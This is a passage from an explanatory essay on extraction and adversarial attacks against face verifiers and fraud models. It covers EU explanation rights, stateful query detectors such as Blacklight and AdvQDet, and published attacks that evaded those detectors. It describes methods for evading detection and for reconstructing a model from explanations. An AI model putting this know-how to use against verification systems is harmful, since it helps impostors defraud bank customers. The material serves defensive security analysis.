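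Knowing which factors mattered most gave the attacker no systematic advantage over changing factors at random. However, LIME, a rival to SHAP, also divides each factor into ranges, such as accounts aged two to five years, and using the edges of those ranges raised agreement between the copy and the original by up to 41 percentage points. By default, LIME takes these edges from the background data rather than the model, at the points that divide the data into quarters, so an attacker with similar data can calculate them. The researchers built an attack that did so and never asked for an explanation. On models with continuous factors, its agreement with the original was 7 points higher than that of the published attack using LIME's edges, and 16 points higher than that of the published attack without them.

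This is good evidence that withholding LIME's ranges protects very little, but weaker evidence that explanations are harmless. The attackers saw probabilities and knew what kind of model they were copying, so they already had most of what they needed. Magara and colleagues also measured agreement, but a fraudster may want the factors themselves, which he can read directly from a ranking whether or not it helps him train a copy.

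### The refused person's claim to reasons

Most people who ask why they failed an identity check are probably honest. If a service that only just meets NIST's error limits gets a million genuine attempts and 10,000 attempts by strangers a day, five of every six refusals are mistakes.

European law gives some of these people a right to an explanation. In case C-203/22, decided in February 2025, a mobile phone company had refused a customer in Austria a contract worth ten euros a month after an automated credit check by Dun & Bradstreet. The Court of Justice of the European Union held that the EU's data protection regulation entitles a person in that position to an intelligible account of the procedure and principles actually applied to her data. The court said that a complicated formula is not enough, but that it may be enough to tell her how far different data would have changed the result,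 which is a counterfactual explanation.

The company had argued that its method was a trade secret. The court ruled that a firm may not refuse disclosure on that ground alone. The firm must show the disputed information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the firm's interests against the customer's and decides how much the customer may see.

The right applies to fully automated decisions that have legal or similarly serious effects. It clearly doesn't cover a phone that fails to recognise its owner and asks for the passcode, but it might cover an automated refusal to open a bank account.

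Article 86 of the EU's AI Act adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the role an AI system played in a decision and of the decision's main elements. The right covers only decisions with serious effects that are based on the high-risk systems in the Act's Annex III, apart from those for critical infrastructure. That list includes remote biometric identification, such as searching a crowd for a face, but not one-to-one verification whose only purpose is to confirm that somebody is who they claim to be. Its entry on credit scoring also excludes systems that detect financial fraud. Article 86 therefore doesn't cover a bank's face check, and most likely doesn't cover its fraud model either, so customers have to rely on data protection law for both.

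Most of the Act has applied since 2 August 2026. An amendment known as the Digital Omnibus has postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 for those listed in Annex III and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products (National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, July 2026). Article 86 is in a different chapter from those duties but depends on the Annex III list, so it is debatable whether anyone can use it before December 2027.

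The case for secrecy is strongest for factors that are easy to fake. If a bank reveals that it distrusts accounts less than a month old, fraudsters will open accounts and wait a month. A letter that truthfully explains a decision to one customer can make a factor useless for screening all customers, and honest customers then pay for the extra fraud.

The first argument for disclosure is that only the refused person can spot some errors. She may know that the bank has recorded the wrong birth date, or that her reference photograph is fifteen years old. Groups of refused people may discover that the system fails them more often than others. Secrecy also protects weak designs. Cryptographers have assumed since the nineteenth century that an enemy will learn how a system works, so they keep only the key secret. A bank that relies on a key in the customer's phone can disclose this without helping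 impostors, who would still need the key.

Explaining a failed face comparison carries little risk. "Your picture was too dark" or "your face did not match the photograph on your card" helps an honest customer and gives an impostor almost no new information. Explaining a fraud score carries more risk, but the form of the explanation makes a large difference. A bank can first confirm by some other means, perhaps at a branch, that the person asking is the customer and not the impostor it refused. It can then name the one factor that would have changed the result, in words and without exact values, and count each explanation against the query limit. The bank can give the full weights to the authority.

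A fraudster whom the bank refuses under his own name can still ask why, as anyone can, and compare the reasons with those his accomplices receive. If the replies include exact numbers, 101 of them could be enough to reconstruct a linear model with 100 factors. The group would learn what to fake but not how much each factor counts if the replies used only words.

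## Detecting extraction from the pattern of queries

A fraud ring that queries a bank from forty accounts, each with its own phone and connection, can stay under every limit the bank sets per account, device or address. But if all forty accounts are working on the same search, the pictures they send may resemble one another. *Stateful detection* keeps a record of past queries and looks for such patterns, so that an operator who can't tell who is asking may still be able to identify related queries and count them together.

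Researchers have developed these detectors mostly on general image classifiers, which sort photographs into categories such as dogs, lorries or traffic signs. The attacker tries to get a picture put in the wrong category while barely changing it, which is close to an impostor's goal of getting one input accepted. The experiments described below all attack such classifiers rather than face verifiers, and faces appear only in one test of false alarms.

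### From a picture to an alarm

For each new picture, the detector computes a *fingerprint*, a short code that is similar for similar pictures, and compares it with the stored fingerprints of earlier pictures. If it is too close to a stored fingerprint, the operator can refuse the query, close the account or ask for another proof of identity. Otherwise the model answers as usual.

*Blacklight* (Li, Shan and colleagues, 2022) uses a fingerprint simple enough to compute by hand. Suppose a picture has six brightness values between 0 and 255. The detector divides each value by 50, drops the remainder, and cuts the resulting sequence into overlapping runs.

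| Picture | Brightness values | After rounding | Runs of three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 103, 148, 52, 201, 180, 30 | 2, 2, 1, 4, 3, 0 | 221, 214, 143, 430 |
| Original with slight changes | 104, 147, 53, 203, 179, 31 | 2, 2, 1, 4, 3, 0 | 221, 214, 143, 430 |
| Unrelated picture | 20, 75, 90, 160, 220, 240 | 0, 1, 1, 3, 4, 4 | 011, 113, 134, 344 |

The slight changes disappear in the rounding, so the first two pictures get the same fingerprint. The real detector, Blacklight, uses runs of 20 or 50 values, scrambles each run with a one-way function and keeps 50 of the results. It flags a picture that shares more than 25 of them with any earlier picture. Before rounding, it adds a secret random pattern to every picture so outsiders can't work out where the rounding steps fall.

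### Why a boundary search repeats itself

An attacker who looks for the decision boundary by repeated halving has to send increasingly similar pictures, ending in near-duplicates if he wants to locate it precisely. If the accepted and refused pictures he starts from differ by 100 brightness steps in some pixel, then after seven halvings the accepted and refused pictures he has narrowed the search to differ by less than one step in that pixel.

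Attacks that improve a picture gradually have the same weakness, because they try many small changes to the current picture to find which ones help. Li and colleagues ran eight published attacks and found that consecutive pictures were 20 to 380 times closer together than random pairs of benign pictures.

The search for a first accepted face leaves no such trail, since the attacker tries one stranger after another. Stateful detection can help only once a face has been accepted and the attacker starts narrowing down the boundary. A limit on consecutive failures stops working in that same phase, so the two defences would complement each other.

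### Two early detectors

Chen, Carlini and Wagner (2019) proposed the first detector of this kind in *Stateful Detection of Black-Box Adversarial Attacks*. The detector keeps a separate record of the pictures each account submits. They trained a network to turn each picture into 256 numbers, so that similar pictures lie close together. The detector raises an alarm when the average distance from a new picture to the 50 nearest earlier pictures in the record falls below a threshold, and the operator then closes the account. They set the threshold so that 0.1% of ordinary pictures would trigger an alarm.

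A boundary search took about 14,720 queries and triggered 288 alarms. Another attack, which estimates the best direction from many nearby pictures, took 325,200 queries and triggered 6,377. Both attacks triggered an alarm about every 51 queries. The detector can't raise alarms more often than that, because it clears its record after each one and needs 50 earlier pictures for the comparison.

Both attacks still succeeded every time. The detector only forced the attacker to open more accounts, about 288 for the cheaper attack, which would cost $317 at the earlier example's price of $1.10 each. An attack that Chen and colleagues designed to evade their own detector needed 97 accounts, but it succeeded only 76% of the time.

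Blacklight avoids this problem by keeping one record for all accounts and refusing individual queries, so opening a new account doesn't help the attacker. Li and colleagues tested it against their eight attacks on four collections of pictures. It detected most of the attacks within two to nine queries and all of them within about 40, and none succeeded within 100,000 queries. With a million pictures on record, it took 4 to 8 milliseconds per small picture, whereas the 2019 detector would have needed 12 seconds to search a shared record of that size.

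### Attackers who know about the detector

In *Investigating Stateful Defenses Against Black-Box Adversarial Examples*, Feng, Hooda and colleagues (2023) got past Blacklight far more often by changing the settings of an attack that Li and colleagues had already tested. On small photographs in ten categories, the protected classifier's accuracy was 91.7% without an attack, 82.2% under the attack's original settings and 6.4% under the new ones. On a larger collection with a thousand categories, accuracy fell from 73.0% to 28.0%.

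In the attacks that succeeded on the small photographs, Blacklight flagged 95.6% of queries under the old settings and 2.4% under the new ones. Feng and colleagues also tried making Blacklight flag queries that resembled each other less closely. This raised accuracy under a retuned attack from 6.8% to 68%, but an attack designed to evade the detector reduced it to 0%.

Two later designs look at more than the closest earlier picture. *Query Provenance Analysis* (2024) judges whole groups of related queries. It argues that comparing one picture with another is unstable because pictures from honest users can be unexpectedly similar. GWAD examines how each picture differs from the one before. A third design, AdvQDet, still uses the closest earlier picture, but finds it with a stronger network trained to recognise a picture despite an attacker's changes. Each paper reports that a sophisticated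 attack on stateful defences never succeeded against its detector.

*On Evaluating Stateful Defence Models against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Ali, Azad and colleagues, 2026) tested these claims and got past all three defences. The table shows the share of pictures for which an attack succeeded, by how far the attacker could change each brightness value.

| Detector | Changes of up to 5% of the brightness range | Changes of up to 9% |
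|---|---|---|
| GWAD | 99.8% | not tested |
| Query Provenance Analysis | 67.5% | 96.0% |
| AdvQDet | 39.0% | 75.5% |

The last two rows combine several runs, up to 22 for AdvQDet, and the right-hand column includes the successes from smaller changes. The attackers saw scores, and Ali and colleagues leave attacks on services that return only labels to future work. A single run against AdvQDet succeeded 21% of the time, so AdvQDet still makes an attack considerably harder, but it doesn't stop an attacker who can try again.

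When the operator also randomly cropped and resized each picture before classifying it, attack success against AdvQDet fell from 75.5% to 49.0%. For customers who score close to a face verifier's threshold, random cropping would have the same drawback as adding noise.

An attacker who knows what kind of similarity a detector measures can adapt his queries to evade it, though he usually needs more queries or gets less precise results. A reported attack success rate of 0% therefore applies only to the attacks that the designers tried. An operator can use such a detector to make attacks harder, but shouldn't loosen any other limit because of it.

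### Honest faces look alike

A detector may mistake a legitimate user's similar images for an attack. A customer who logs in at the same desk every morning sends her bank almost the same picture every day, and if the first attempt is blurred, she sends another a few seconds later. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* raises the same concern about stills from a security camera.

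Hooda, Mangaokar and colleagues (2023), in *Theoretically Principled Trade-off for Stateful Defenses against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks*, prove that such similarity limits what any detector of this type can achieve. In the simplest case, honest pictures differ from one another by *M* on average, and the detector flags any pair that differs by *τ* or less. At most a share M/τ of honest pairs can differ by more than *τ*, since otherwise the average would exceed *M*. The detector therefore flags at least 1 − M/τ of honest pairs. An operator who tolerates false alarms on a share *a* of pairs must keep

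τ ≤ M/(1 − a)

Suppose unrelated photographs differ by 100 on average, while one customer's selfies differ by 20. With *a* at 1%, *τ* can be at most 101 for the photographs and about 20 for the selfies, and the detector misses any attack whose pictures are further apart than *τ*. In practice *τ* usually has to be lower still, because a threshold close to the average distance would flag a large share of honest pairs. In Hooda and colleagues' experiments on everyday photographs, every gain in detection brought more false alarms.

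Blacklight's false alarm rate was below 0.1% on clearly distinct pictures and averaged 0.37% on photographs that Li and colleagues found by searching a photo website for one word at a time. On about 554,000 frames from videos of celebrities' faces, the rate was 1.74%. An ordinary fingerprint for finding altered copies of a picture flagged 67% of the video frames, so the false alarm rate depends heavily on the choice of fingerprint. Li and colleagues had first removed 33,227 frames that exactly duplicated others, and including them would have raised Blacklight's rate to about 7%. A live camera rarely produces exact duplicates, so 1.74% is probably the better guide to a login page, though video frames of celebrities are a poor substitute for customers' selfies.

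Even a low false-positive rate produces many false alarms when attacks are rare. Suppose a service receives a million honest logins a day, and one attacker sends 2,000 queries, the number needed for the most efficient published reconstruction from yes-or-no answers. The detector flags 95% of the attacker's queries.

| Honest queries flagged | False alarms per day | Share of alarms that are real if he attacks in one day | The same if he takes 100 days |
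|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1,000 | 66% | 1.9% |
| 0.37% | 3,700 | 34% | 0.5% |
| 1.74% | 17,400 | 10% | 0.1% |

At the rate measured on video frames, nine out of ten alarms would be triggered by honest customers, even on the day of a fast attack. If the attacker spread the queries over 100 days, honest customers would trigger nearly all the alarms.

Grouping the alarms by customer makes them far more useful. If a million customers each log in once a day, no customer can trigger more than 100 false alarms in 100 days, while the attack triggers 1,900 alarms about a single person. However, the budget of 200 attempts from unfamiliar devices would have stopped this attack after a tenth of the queries, without comparing any pictures.

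Stateful detection is therefore more useful when queries can't be counted per target, as when an attacker copies a decision rule through many accounts. Hooda and colleagues describe a detector called SEAT that forced an attacker to create as many as 65 accounts to copy one model. SEAT relies on the attacker making new queries by slightly altering old ones, so someone who sends ordinary, unrelated photographs doesn't produce the pattern it looks for.

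It is also harder to choose a response to an alarm for a login than for a photo-sorting service. Li and colleagues prefer refusing the query because an honest user then loses only one answer. But a customer refused at login will immediately retry with nearly the same picture, which the detector will flag again, so it would be better to ask for her passcode.

AdvQDet returns the stored answer to the most similar earlier picture, which would be a bad rule for a verifier. A customer who failed in dim light might be refused again after switching on a lamp, and a lookalike might be accepted as the account holder. Ali and colleagues show this kind of confusion among German traffic signs that differ only in small details. AdvQDet wrongly flagged 99.5% of signs for a speed limit of 80 as repeats of other signs, and still flagged 73% under a stricter setting.

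### A hundred different faces

These detectors would find almost nothing in the 100-query attack on similarity scores, because its artificial faces resemble one another no more than strangers do and none is a small correction of an earlier one. The 2019 detector would search for 50 similar earlier queries and find none, and Blacklight would register 100 new faces. A transferred attack needs no earlier queries, so it leaves even less to detect, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge.

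A defender could still detect reuse of the same list of faces by keeping a record of the pictures submitted for all customers. The published attack uses the same faces for every victim, so the first picture sent about the second victim would exactly match one already on record. Two live photographs practically never agree in every pixel, so an exact repeat under another customer's name is strong evidence of an uploaded file. The record wouldn't protect the first victim, and an attacker who expected the check could prepare for it.

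Many different faces tried on one account are also suspicious. Honest attempts nearly all show the same person, with perhaps a few from relatives who share a tablet. A verifier already computes a template for every attempt, so it could count how many clearly different people have tried to pass as one customer and require another authentication factor after, say, the tenth. Unlike a count of consecutive failures, this count wouldn't reset when the customer logged in. It would also catch an attacker trying one stranger's face after another to get a first acceptance. General image detectors have no such check because the images they receive aren't expected to show a particular account holder.

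Preparing the 2026 attack leaves an ambiguous trace at the comparison service. The attacker compares 100 artificial faces with one another, so each appears in 99 comparisons. An honest customer produces the same pattern on a larger scale when measuring the false match rate by comparing every test photograph with every other.

The operator can also watch scores that it doesn't reveal. *Enhancing Stateful Detection of Adversarial Attacks with Soft-labels' Temporality* describes an earlier method that flags accounts with many queries close to the decision boundary. In a verifier, these would be attempts that score just above or below the threshold. Someone narrowing down one customer's boundary would produce hundreds of them, while most genuine logins score well above the threshold. The warning may come late, because an attacker whose queries are already near the boundary may be about to succeed.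 This check would also miss the hundred artificial faces, since most of them would score far below the threshold.

### What the operator has to keep

A detector that compares pictures has to store something about each one. Chen and colleagues warn that keeping users' queries longer than necessary creates a privacy risk, which is partly why they store 256 numbers per picture. This works well for pictures of lorries, but a list of numbers that places similar faces close together may come close to being a template, and attackers can turn templates back into faces. A bank that compared faces on customers' phones to avoid holding templates would then be collecting something similar to detect attacks. A thief who stole the record could learn about customers' faces without sending any queries, which would undermine the assumption that queries are the attacker's only source.

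Blacklight's scrambled fingerprints are safer because they are hard to turn back into a picture. But they aren't anonymous, because someone who obtained both the record and the secret pattern could check whether a photograph they already had was among the queries.

Storage is a smaller obstacle. A million Blacklight fingerprints take up about 2 gigabytes, and according to Ali and colleagues, AdvQDet would need about 95 gigabytes for 100 queries from each of a million users. But as the record grows, a new picture is more likely to match a stored one by chance, and some detectors slow down. Most designs therefore clear the record regularly, in Blacklight's case every day or two.

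Clearing the record protects customers' privacy but helps a patient attacker, who can continue once his earlier queries are deleted. Li and colleagues estimate that, with daily clearing, the fastest such attack on Blacklight would take 1,092 days, or about three years. Ali and colleagues found that restarting an attack on AdvQDet over ten runs raised its success rate from 21% to 39% without larger changes to the pictures. Three years would be long enough to protect a fraud model but not a face, so for faces the bank would have to keep its record for decades. That is much easier to justify for a count of each customer's queries than for fingerprints of her pictures.
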